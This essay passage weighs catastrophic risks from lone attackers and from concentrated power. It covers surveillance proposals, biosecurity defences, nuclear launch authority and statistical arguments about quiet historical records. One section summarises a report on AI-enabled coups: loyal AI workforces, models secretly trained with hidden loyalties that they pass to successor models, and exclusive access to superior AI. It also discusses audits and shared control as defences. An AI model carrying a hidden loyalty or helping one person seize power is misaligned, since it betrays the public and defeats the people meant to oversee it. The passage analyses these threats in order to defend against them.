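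The decision is difficult to postpone until such a weapon appears, because a reliable surveillance system might take many years to build, whereas a scientific article and a helpful blog post could make a new weapon available within days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. But he admits that its existence could make oppression more likely, since a future government would only need to switch it on.

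False alarms would also be a serious problem. Bostrom imagines that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be 8,000 plotters worldwide, and that ratio would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people. To stay within it, the system could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000. If it flagged one in 1,000, eight million innocent people would be imprisoned. Human officers could investigate before making arrests, but they would still have millions of innocent people to question.

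### Hanson's objection and Huemer's missing option

Robin Hanson's main objection, in Overcoming Bias, is that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that a rule designed for the most extreme case imaginable may work badly in ordinary ones. He also thinks it is very hard to compare unlikely disasters on opposite sides, because nobody has a good way to put numbers on them. Governments that are too weak might fail to stop an individual from releasing a plague, while a world government that is too strong might become a permanent tyranny. Hanson complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger government without looking as hard for new dangers.

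Bostrom could reply that waiting for an extreme case to become ordinary is no use if the first one destroys civilisation. That is a good reason to prepare, but not necessarily to watch everyone. Hanson also favours preparation, but he wants to improve how governments make decisions, so that stronger powers would do more good and less harm. He doubts that existing institutions are ready, because he thinks they responded badly to earlier fears about extreme forms of nanotechnology.

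Huemer thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism, which favours a minimal state, until he considered the destructive power of a single person. He reasons that if technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and somebody would do it the next day.

Huemer then considers possible solutions, starting with restrictions on particular technologies. He says these have worked so far because only a few technologies were dangerous enough to need them, but future governments may not recognise every danger in time. Defences have the same weakness. His third option is to end privacy and monitor everyone, "especially" government officials. He leaves the fourth, "(d) A better alternative", blank and asks his readers to fill it in.

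One reader suggested making the sellers of dangerous products liable for what buyers do with them, which would give sellers a strong reason to check their customers. Others hoped people could become more moral. Huemer answered that evolution and culture already discourage suicide and murder, but only enough to make them rare. Rarity isn't enough if any one of eight billion people can end the world. When another reader objected that states have done far more killing than individuals, Huemer agreed, but said this didn't solve the problem posed by individuals.

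Huemer reaches his conclusion by extending a trend to the point where one person could destroy the world in an afternoon with ordinary household objects. If that were possible, his conclusion would be hard to avoid, but the history of lone attackers gives little sign of such a steady trend. Someone who wants to start a pandemic today still has to obtain materials, learn skills and keep working for months. Each of these gives other people a chance to notice, even if nobody is made to wear a camera.

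ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an August 2026 report in which RAND researchers plan nine overlapping defences against biological attacks at least ten times as bad as Covid-19. The researchers conclude that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, while a state is harder to block but easier to deter. If three safeguards each stop 80 per cent of amateurs and their failures are independent, fewer than one amateur in 100 gets past all three. A skilled insider might still get past all three, because the same respectable job and plausible explanation would satisfy each check.

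The RAND researchers also suggest combining warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. An odd question to a chatbot or an odd order for DNA means little alone, but both from the same person within a month might justify a visit. Combining these signs would still reduce privacy somewhat, and it wouldn't reveal what someone had asked a downloaded model. But it is much narrower surveillance than Bostrom's, and a plausible start on Huemer's option (d) as long as attackers need things that other people sell. Several of the RAND defences would be weaker if the United States adopted them alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

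## When the unstable person is already in charge

DNA suppliers, AI companies and the police can watch for suspicious strangers. They are in a much weaker position if the dangerous person is a head of state or runs the AI company. Someone like that doesn't need to be able to do much damage alone, because they can order other people to do harm. The traditional limit on this power is that somebody has to carry out the orders.

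### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler needs soldiers to fight, officials to run the state and engineers to keep the electricity on. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize a country, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this need spreads power through society. Even a dictator depends on people who could refuse orders, resign or expose a plan.

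Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, as long as they could keep other forces from intervening. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Needing helpers restrains rulers less than it restrains Kelly's lone villain, because a government can pay, conscript and threaten people. Many soldiers and officials have obeyed terrible orders. But Amodei points out that people are often willing to be only so inhumane, and this has limited how far autocracies can go.

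### One person's order to launch

The United States already has one system built to carry out a single person's order as quickly as possible. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Generals can give advice, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the decision, even if the United States strikes first. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, which might leave the president less than ten minutes to decide how to respond.

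This authority began partly as a restraint on the military. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *The President and the Bomb* (2016) that President Truman saw the order to bomb Hiroshima but did not issue it. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman banned further atomic attacks without his permission. Under President Kennedy, the government began fitting weapons with electronic locks that open only with a code. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that sole authority is one of the measures meant to stop a rogue commander or a mistake in a missile silo from starting a war.

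Everyone below the president who works with nuclear weapons faces strict checks. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, followed by regular reassessment. Under the two-person rule, at least two screened people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise if the other does something wrong. But nobody has to countersign the president's order to use the weapons. Wellerstein writes that the main check on the president is the election, in which voters can reject a candidate they wouldn't trust with the bomb.

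In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. In a letter he later read on Radiolab (2017), he wrote of "a degree of doubt" about whether he might one day receive an "invalid, unlawful order". According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the Air Force removed him from the course and told him that the answer was beyond his "need to know". Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He lost his appeals, left the Air Force and became a long-distance lorry driver.

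Wellerstein thinks the Air Force was protecting nuclear deterrence, not punishing an insult to the president. Deterrence depends on enemies believing that the missiles will launch when the president orders it, and an officer who stops to ask about the president's sanity weakens that belief.

American officers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, but few of them could tell that a launch order was unlawful. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that missile crews would not know why the president had ordered a launch and would presume the order was legal. Only the senior officers at the command centre, and probably the head of US Strategic Command, would know enough to object. Robert Kehler, a former head of the command, told Knight-Boyle he couldn't imagine those officers simply obeying an illegal order, though he conceded it was possible in theory. Kurtz (2024),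 in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization*, is more confident that the public can count on the military's integrity.

Knight-Boyle thinks a president is very unlikely to get away with an illegal strike on an ordinary day. She worries more about an erratic president during a war, when it is much easier to argue that a strike is lawful. Greg Weaver, an expert she interviewed, said that an attack killing seven million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans. Officers' duty to refuse illegal orders would be little help against a reckless but legal one.

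### The story about Nixon

The most famous case of officials restraining a president may not have happened as people tell it. President Nixon was drinking heavily in the summer of 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending his presidency. The Atlantic's *The President's Weapon* (2025) reports that he told two members of Congress, including Charles Rose, the source of the story, that he could pick up the telephone and millions of people would be dead 25 minutes later. According to the article, Nixon was probably describing the burden of the job rather than making a threat. Other versions give the number as 70 million, and Slate's version takes place at a dinner party.

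The more important claim is that James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told the military to check any nuclear order from Nixon with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Knight-Boyle reports this as fact, but historians disagree. Stanley Kutler, a historian of Watergate, argued in History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* that the story came from Schlesinger himself and that no document or other official supports it. Gil Troy replied on the same site, in *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History*, that most historians believe the story and that nobody would have written down such an order.

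TIME's *An Anonymous Trump Official Claims Insiders Are 'Thwarting' Him* describes a *New York Times* article from 25 August 1974, in which a senior Pentagon official said that Schlesinger had worried about Nixon or an aide contacting military units directly. The official called the concern hypothetical, and Schlesinger said he had been careful not to interfere with the lawful chain of command. But according to Pearls and Irritations, Troy suspects that Schlesinger leaked a similar story to the *Washington Post*, so the newspaper reports may not be independent evidence. There is much better evidence that Schlesinger kept a close watch than that he gave himself a veto.

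A later case is better documented, because the general involved testified about it to Congress. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. He also asked the officers who handle nuclear orders to call him if they received one. Knight-Boyle notes that those officers would have had no obligation to follow Milley's instructions, or Schlesinger's. If either man had tried to block a lawful order, he could have succeeded only if other people chose to break the rules with him.

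### How AI could replace the people who refuse

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove the need for cooperation. All three require AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, when their report came out.

- **Loyal AI workforces.** A leader replaces soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey the leader. This could happen without a plot. For instance, an army in a hurry might train robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict.
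- **Hidden loyalties.** A company executive secretly trains an AI model to serve the executive while it appears to serve everyone. If the model then helps to build its successors, it can pass on the same loyalty, until a version of it ends up controlling military equipment.
- **Exclusive access.** One person or a small group has AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. They could use it to take control of an army's robots, build weapons in secret or outmanoeuvre political opponents.

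The surveillance system that one consultant built in Mali with Claude's help is an early, much less dramatic example of the first. Hidden loyalties are less advanced. Researchers have trained models to conceal their aims, but Forethought described these deceptions as basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. That protection would weaken if AI replaced the colleagues.

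AI helpers also differ from human ones because many of them may be copies of the same model. Suppose a president asks 20 officers to help with a coup. Each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to expose the plan. If the officers decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 per cent. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all make the same choice, so the chance of a refusal could be close to 10 per cent. But if the developer had trained the model well, every copy would refuse, and the promotions or threats that might sway a human officer wouldn't work on any of them.

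### Leaders with the wrong motives

Amodei worries substantially more about large, established actors seizing power than about individuals causing destruction. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come next. They normally have safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might bypass those safeguards. He then lists undemocratic countries with large data centres, followed by AI companies.

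Amodei admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to put AI companies on the list. They have the models, the data centres and daily contact with millions of users, whom they could try to manipulate. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or very suspicious. His ranking is a judgement, and it partly suits Anthropic, which provides AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, although the inclusion of AI companies goes against its interests.

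Bostrom's apocalyptic residual is a tiny share of the population, but people with dangerous personalities may be much more common among rulers. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes, and that such people often rise to power. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* adds Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others. Together, the four traits are called the "dark tetrad".

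Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of people have these traits to a dangerous degree, and that such people are ten times as likely as others to become a national leader. About 9 per cent of leaders would then have them. The chance that at least one of the nine nuclear-armed states has such a leader would be about 58 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if the traits had no effect on who became a leader.

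Nobody knows the true figures, because it is hard to diagnose a dead dictator from biographies, and a list of the worst rulers leaves out any with similar personalities who did little harm. Most tyrants have wanted a country to rule, so a malevolent leader is a more obvious danger to freedom, and to particular groups of people, than to everyone at once.

Althaus and Baumann want to reduce the influence of malevolent people, partly by finding better ways to measure malevolent traits. A test might help a company choose its executives, but a dictator would probably not agree to take one. It would also miss leaders who become unstable for other reasons. Nixon's drinking was a crisis rather than a lifelong trait. Knight-Boyle notes that Kennedy took strong painkillers and that Ronald Reagan was diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease five years after leaving office.

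### Would anyone notice, or catch up?

One objection to the idea of an AI-enabled coup is that other people would notice. Forethought accepts that building an army today is slow and visible, so a government would shut down a private one long before it became a threat, but it argues that AI could design weapons and run factories with hardly any human witnesses. The factories would still need land, electricity and raw materials, and the buildings would be visible by satellite. Secrecy is therefore most plausible if the work takes months rather than years, or if the factories already make something innocent, such as delivery drones.

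Noticing the danger may also not help if there is never an obvious moment to act. Amodei suggests that a government could take control through surveillance and propaganda alone, without an invasion or other military action that would prompt a response.

Another objection is that rivals have comparable AI. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that competitors will soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and that open models will eventually follow. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, which supports this. If the lag stays that short, nobody will have exclusive access to a given capability for long.

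Being only slightly behind is riskier for a rival if AI speeds up research. If research became ten times as fast, a rival six months behind would lack five years of progress at the old pace, and its drones or computer defences could be far out of date. Amodei likewise thinks only comparably powerful AI could provide countermeasures.

Equal strength between countries also does little to protect the people inside them. Amodei imagines several powers that can't defeat one another but can each repress their own citizens, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. These rival governments would have powerful AI that ordinary people lacked.

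The strongest obstacle for now is probably physical. Drones and robots need parts, repairs and fuel, and people still do much of that work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but it says robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task. A plotter might not need to replace everybody, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups. A plotter could also hack into an army's robots instead of building their own, but only once the army relied on them. Governments have years to decide how much of their armies to automate and who should control the machines if the leader in AI stays only slightly ahead, but they may automate in a panic if the leader pulls ahead suddenly.

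### The conflict between the two risks

Rees feared that millions of people would have the means to cause mass destruction. Amodei also fears too few "fingers on the button", meaning that one person or a handful could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Restricting powerful tools leaves fewer people able to cause such destruction, but can make it easier for a leader who still has them to dominate. Spreading the tools widely has the opposite effects.

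The table extends a comparison that Forethought makes between the two risks.

| Who can use a dangerous capability | Risk that one leader seizes power | Risk from terrorists and other outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Low, unless someone gets round the safeguards and becomes the only user | Low |
| One leader | Very high | Low, unless someone steals the model |
| Several bodies that check one another | Lower | Somewhat higher, because there are more places to steal it from |
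| Everyone | Usually lower, because others can respond | High if the capability helps with weapons |

A government might reasonably put all advanced AI research into one secure project to keep it from terrorists and foreign spies. Forethought warns that this would make it easier for one person to take over in a coup, because no outside organisation would know enough to check the project's models for hidden loyalties, and the army would depend on a single supplier.

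Wide access doesn't fully protect against coups either. The Mythos post argues that as hacking tools spread, a smaller group could disrupt a government at a critical moment. The plotters wouldn't need overwhelming force if they could shut down key computers then.

### Shared control, audits and limits on insiders

The option in the third row of the table is the most promising, because it avoids both limiting access to a single user and releasing the AI to the public. Forethought would treat each capability differently. Several government bodies would oversee AI that designs weapons, and the people who secure critical systems would get powerful hacking tools before anyone else. Employees and auditors would have access to AI that does AI research. Strategic advice is less useful to a terrorist, so it could usually go to the public.

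For military AI, Forethought suggests that different officers should each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general who wanted a large force would have to persuade them. Alternatively, any large operation could require approval from several officials, and a court could veto an unlawful one. Armies could also buy from several suppliers and install an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. More tentatively, Forethought proposes banning the use of autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.

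Audits would look for hidden loyalties. A model could behave perfectly in every conversation until the person it secretly served gave an order, so auditors would need to inspect the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code. Companies could make tampering harder by giving different teams control of different stages of training and having more than one person review every change. They could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so anyone could check whether somebody had altered it.

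These limits have to apply to the chief executive as well as to junior staff. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons doesn't apply to the person with the most power, and an AI company could easily repeat that mistake. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, and not to let one individual use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. Davidson said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that AI systems could help if developers trained them to follow the law and report suspicious requests to several powerful people instead of one.

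Most of these measures also make theft and misuse by outsiders harder. The aims of restraining the person in charge and stopping outsiders conflict most over open-weight models, which the developer can't monitor. Sharing control also slows decisions, because if two people must approve an order, one of them may be asleep, dead or unwilling. Wellerstein makes this point about nuclear weapons, where a delay could weaken deterrence. He also doubts that Congress could easily limit the president's authority under the Constitution.

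But not every decision is equally urgent. Members of Congress who want to limit the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons generally accept that the president could not consult Congress during a nuclear attack. A first strike usually leaves more time, and bills before Congress would restrict first strikes or require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out one ordered without a declaration of war. Governments could similarly let military AI shoot down an incoming missile at once but require several people to approve an operation in the capital.

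Politicians can also use safeguards against a coup to fight their rivals. A reader commenting on LessWrong's *AI-enabled coups* imagined leaders using the danger as an excuse to install their allies in AI companies, but did not endorse this cynical view. Overseers from several parties and institutions would be harder to capture than overseers chosen by one president.

Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still expects them to help, because some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along, and because people who rely on a safeguard would have a reason to resist its removal. The safeguards would have to be in place before AI could help much with a coup, since after that the person they are meant to restrain might be able to block them.

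## What the absence of catastrophe so far proves

Safeguards take money and time, and sometimes restrict freedom, and people who have to live with them can fairly point out that the danger has been slow to arrive. H. G. Wells gave an early version of the warning in 1914, and no individual has caused a catastrophe since. Premise 5 is that this record does not refute the rest of the argument. To test that premise, we need to know how likely a century without such a catastrophe would have been if the danger were real. The less likely it would have been, the stronger the record is as evidence against the argument.

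### The optimist's case

Steven Pinker drew an optimistic conclusion from the record when he bet against Martin Rees in 2017, and he repeats his reasons in an article they wrote together. He argued that doomsday predictions are easy to make and have all been false so far. People treat pessimists as serious and responsible and optimists as naive, which rewards gloom whether or not it is justified. And if an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened before, Pinker wrote, "the odds are stacked against it".

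The point about rewards is a good reason to discount warnings, but not to ignore them. If burnt toast has set off a smoke alarm 50 times, the next alarm is poor evidence of a fire, but the house can still burn down. A correct warning can also look false afterwards if people act on it, so Pinker's example of a false alarm, the "Y2K bug", may not have been one. Some people expected the bug to crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000. Programmers had spent years repairing software before that date, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

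Pinker's remark about unprecedented events is a sound starting point, since most specific disasters that anyone can imagine will not happen next year. But the same rule would have been wrong on 5 August 1945, the day before an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Rees replied that a long run of good years can mislead when losses are much larger than gains, as investors find when a crash wipes out decades of profit. Pinker partly agreed, accepting that wars and pandemics have a "thick tail", so extreme cases are unlikely but not astronomically unlikely. The two therefore disagreed mainly about how high the risk was.

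### Bostrom's urn and the claim of luck

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that destroys civilisation. He denies that this is due to careful or wise policy and writes, "We have just been lucky." As far as he can tell, no civilisation has ever destroyed itself with its own inventions, although other people's inventions have destroyed some. Ocean-going ships and European weapons, for example, were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

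A long run of harmless draws shows that black balls are not common. Suppose people have made 1,000 important inventions. If one ball in 100 were black, the chance of having drawn none so far would be only about 1 in 23,000. If one ball in 2,000 were black, that chance would be about 61 per cent, so the record would be unsurprising, but the chance of drawing at least one in the next 1,000 inventions would still be 39 per cent. Bostrom's hypothesis requires only one black ball in the urn, and no run of harmless draws can rule that out.

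The claim about luck is harder to support, because a good outcome can come from either luck or care. A driver who gets home safely may have been careful or may have fallen asleep on an empty road. Bostrom's best evidence for luck is that no institution was ready for the possibility that nuclear bombs would be easy to make.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, objects to the urn analogy itself. He writes that luck is notoriously hard to prove in science and that random draws are at best a very crude model of how technology develops. Engineers build on existing methods, then test and improve the result, so he thinks it should be possible to map technologies that do not exist yet. People could then look into the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. He compares this to taking a broken car to a mechanic. The owner sees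 thousands of parts and doesn't know which one has failed, but the mechanic knows what each group of parts does and which ones tend to break.

Physicists have done something like this at least once. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, members of the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. Nine years later, though, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll released the energy of about 15 million tons of TNT instead of the roughly six million American scientists expected, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients. Ćirković accepts that a full map would be very difficult to make, but argues that people have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them.

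If he is right that inventions are not random draws, the absence of catastrophe so far is less reassuring in one way. A random sample from an urn is a fair guide to what remains inside, but people tend to make the easy inventions first, and later ones build on them and can be more powerful. The first thousand inventions may therefore be a poor guide to the next thousand. Foresight could make future inventions safer than past ones, but the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence that anyone has that foresight.

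### How much a quiet record can prove

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its past frequency. If the event has happened in *s* of the past *n* years, the estimated chance that it will happen next year is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep the rule from treating an event as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet. For an event with no precedent, such as one person killing a million people, *s* is zero and the estimate is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2).

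The result depends heavily on when the count begins.

| Start of the record | Why someone might start there | Quiet years to 2026 | Estimated chance next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | 81 | 1.2% |
| 2002 | Scientists make poliovirus by chemical synthesis | 24 | 3.8% |
| 2022 | AI assistants come into wide use | 4 | 17% |

The 17 per cent is high because the rule has only four years of data behind it, and it is not a sensible forecast of the chance that someone will kill a million people next year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule gives every event a 50 per cent chance of happening in the first period, which is far too high for most things that have never happened. It recommends starting from a lower figure based on similar events or common sense. If someone starts at 1 per cent and gives that figure as much weight as 100 years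 of observations, four years without a catastrophe reduce it only to 0.96 per cent. Whether the final estimate is 17 per cent or about 1 per cent therefore depends almost entirely on the starting figure.

The answer can also change with the unit of time. If the past four years count as a single period, Laplace's rule gives a 33 per cent chance of the event in the next four. If they count as 48 separate months, it gives 49 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) correct this problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. Under their version, if an event has never happened in *n* years of observation, the chance that it will happen within the next *m* years is *m* ÷ (*m* + *n*). That gives 1.2 per cent for next year after 81 years without the event and 20 per cent after four, so the correction doesn't make the short record any more informative.

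A better approach is to compare specific estimates of the *hazard rate*, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. Suppose an optimist puts it at 0.1 per cent and a pessimist at 5 per cent. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 0.999<sup>4</sup>, or 99.6 per cent, if the optimist is right, and 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 81.5 per cent, if the pessimist is right. Four such years therefore favour the optimist's estimate by about 1.2 to 1, the ratio of the two probabilities. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should now give the optimist's a probability of 55 per cent.

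After 40 years without a catastrophe, the ratio would be about 7.5 to 1, and the same person should be 88 per cent confident in the lower rate. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 60 years. The pessimist's rate is frightening, averaging a catastrophe about every 20 years, but the first four years without one would hardly distinguish it from a rate 50 times lower.

Even the record since 1945 is consistent with a wide range of risks. By the usual 95 per cent standard, 81 years without a catastrophe rule out a constant hazard rate above about 3.6 per cent a year. But such a record is only about twice as likely at a rate of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 53 per cent a year. Pinker can therefore use the long record against anyone who thinks that a lone killer has been likely to cause a catastrophe every decade since the war, but he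 can't use the short one to argue that AI has made little difference.

The relevant record may also be shorter than four years. The assistants of 2022 were much less capable than today's, and the Active Site trial found at most a modest benefit from the models of mid-2025. If AI only recently became useful to a would-be mass killer, or has not yet done so, most of those four years provide no evidence about what happens when such a person has useful AI.

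### When the hazard rate changes

All of this arithmetic assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which people who worry about AI deny. The table shows what happens if the hazard rate instead starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every year.

| Period | Hazard rate in each year | Chance of a catastrophe in the period, if none came earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 4 | 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% | 1.5% |
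| Years 5 to 8 | 1.6%, 3.2%, 6.4%, 12.8% | 22% |
| Years 9 and 10 | 25.6%, 51.2% | 64% |

If the annual risk of catastrophe started at 0.1 per cent and doubled every year, the risk over the second four years would be about 15 times as high as over the first four. Yet someone looking back at the end of the fourth year would see no catastrophes and might expect four more years like them. The record would barely help them tell the doubling risk from a constant 0.1 per cent, since it would favour the constant rate by only 1.01 to 1. After eight years without a catastrophe, the ratio would still be only 1.3 to 1, and the chance of a catastrophe in the following year would be one in four.

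The doubling is a made-up example, and it could not continue for long, because the rate would pass 100 per cent in the eleventh year. The hazard rate could also fall. Better screening of DNA orders or faster vaccines might make the next decade safer than the last, and an estimate based on the past record would then be too high. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In his story about home-made nuclear bombs, the dangerous period begins when somebody discovers the easy method and ends if somebody finds an affordable defence. The absence of catastrophe before the discovery therefore can't be used to estimate the risk after it.

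Attempts could become more frequent as more people become capable of them, even if human nature stays the same. Suppose, generously, that the 30,000 people whom Esvelt credits with the skill to build a virus could all have carried out an attack at any time in the past ten years and none of them tried. That makes 300,000 person-years without an attempt. By the same 95 per cent standard, this rules out a yearly chance of more than about one in 100,000 per person, which is useful evidence that skilled people rarely want to carry out such an attack. But if AI gave ten million people the same ability and they tried at just under that rate, there would be almost 100 attempts a year. The record of a small group of experts also can't show that a much larger and different group would be safe.

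### Anthropic shadow

Some writers think even a very long record without catastrophe would prove little, because people can only look back on a past they survived. This would be an *observer selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival doesn't show that planet-destroying events are rare, since observers always find themselves in places that have escaped.

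Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the argument to disasters that might leave survivors, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. In their example, there is a 50 per cent chance of such an eruption in a million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth:

- On 500 planets there is no eruption, and everyone survives.
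- On the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive on only 50.
- People are therefore alive on 550 planets, and 50 of these have had an eruption, or one in 11.

The true chance of an eruption was one in two, 5.5 times the rate among surviving planets. Inhabitants who judged the danger by that rate would badly underestimate it, and the error grows as the disaster gets deadlier. For a disaster that always kills everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence at all.

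In 1983 Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut argued that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth, because natural cosmic rays have hit the Earth and the Moon with far more energy for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be here to notice if a collision had destroyed the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom found a way around this problem. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck, but Earth formed rather late. They calculated that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years, so the conclusion was still reassuring.

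In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the supposed bias doesn't exist. He accepts that survivors tend to have seen fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But he says the argument for the bias overlooks that surviving for a long time is itself evidence that the rate is low. In his view, the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a fair estimate of the true rate.

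Suppose there are 1,000 calm planets, where every civilisation survives, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where 90 per cent die out. That leaves civilisations on 1,000 calm planets and 100 dangerous ones. If every surviving civilisation bets that its planet is calm, ten out of 11 win. Survival is therefore good evidence of living on a calm planet, even though no civilisation could have observed its own extinction.

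Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She studies Earth's geological record and sees many eruptions, none of them fatal. She can estimate the danger from this record, just as she could estimate a coin's bias by tossing it. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same record. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas can't see why that should change their estimates of the danger. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about some of the rules of probability behind this argument.

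The dispute has very little bearing on lone attackers, because most people would survive even a very large massacre. If someone had killed five million people in 1995, more than 99.9 per cent of the world's population would have survived, and everyone would know about it. Even a disaster that just met Bostrom's threshold for devastation would leave 85 per cent of humanity alive. If we treat that as an 85 per cent chance that we would survive to observe the record, the formula in *Anthropic Shadow* implies that we would underestimate the risk by a factor of less than 1.2. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars. People who defend premise 5 should therefore argue that the record is short and the risk may be changing, and use anthropic shadow only when discussing human extinction.

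A full-scale nuclear war is closer to the borderline. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a post about different ways of reasoning about one's own existence, compares a world in which the risk of extinction in the Cold War was high with one in which it was low. If anthropic shadow were correct, someone born after the Cold War would learn nothing from its peaceful end about which world they were in, but the post rejects this. If the chance of extinction was, say, 80 per cent in one world and 5 per cent in the other, the chance of survival was 20 per cent in the first and 95 per cent in the second, so survival is evidence for the safer world by nearly five to one.

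### Nuclear near misses

People disagree about whether the narrow escapes of the Cold War show luck or good safeguards. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through several of the steps needed to arm it, but a safety switch stayed in the safe position. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a huge Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked radar stations and satellites, which had detected nothing. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so.

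The 1979 case is the best evidence that safeguards work, since the military had built independent sensors so that one faulty computer could not start a war. The bomb in North Carolina had a safeguard that worked, but engineers don't like to depend on one switch. Petrov's case looks most like luck, because a more obedient officer might have passed on the warning as real. Even then, other people would have had to believe it and order a launch, so Petrov's decision may not have been the only thing that prevented a war.

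Near misses are evidence that dangerous situations arise often, which raises the estimated risk. When they end safely, they are also evidence that such situations usually do, which lowers it. Suppose there were ten serious near misses. If each had a one-in-ten chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war all ten times would have been about 35 per cent. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would have been about 99 per cent. Ten safe outcomes would therefore favour effective safeguards over luck by nearly three to one. Similarly, Ćirković and colleagues found in their model that people who have survived several disasters have reason to think that such disasters are not usually fatal.

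A three-to-one ratio is not overwhelming, and a one-in-ten chance of war in each crisis is still compatible with what happened. How each incident ended matters more than how many there were. Investigators should be reassured if an alarm ended because several independent checks all worked, but not if it ended because someone who would have escalated it happened to be on holiday.

This also applies to failed attacks by small groups. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks were near misses of a sort, but they failed largely because the group lacked skill, which AI might supply, and not because the police stopped them. A failed attack would be more reassuring if a DNA supplier or a vigilant colleague had prevented it, because those defences could still work against someone with AI's help.

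### How Rees and Pinker settled their bet

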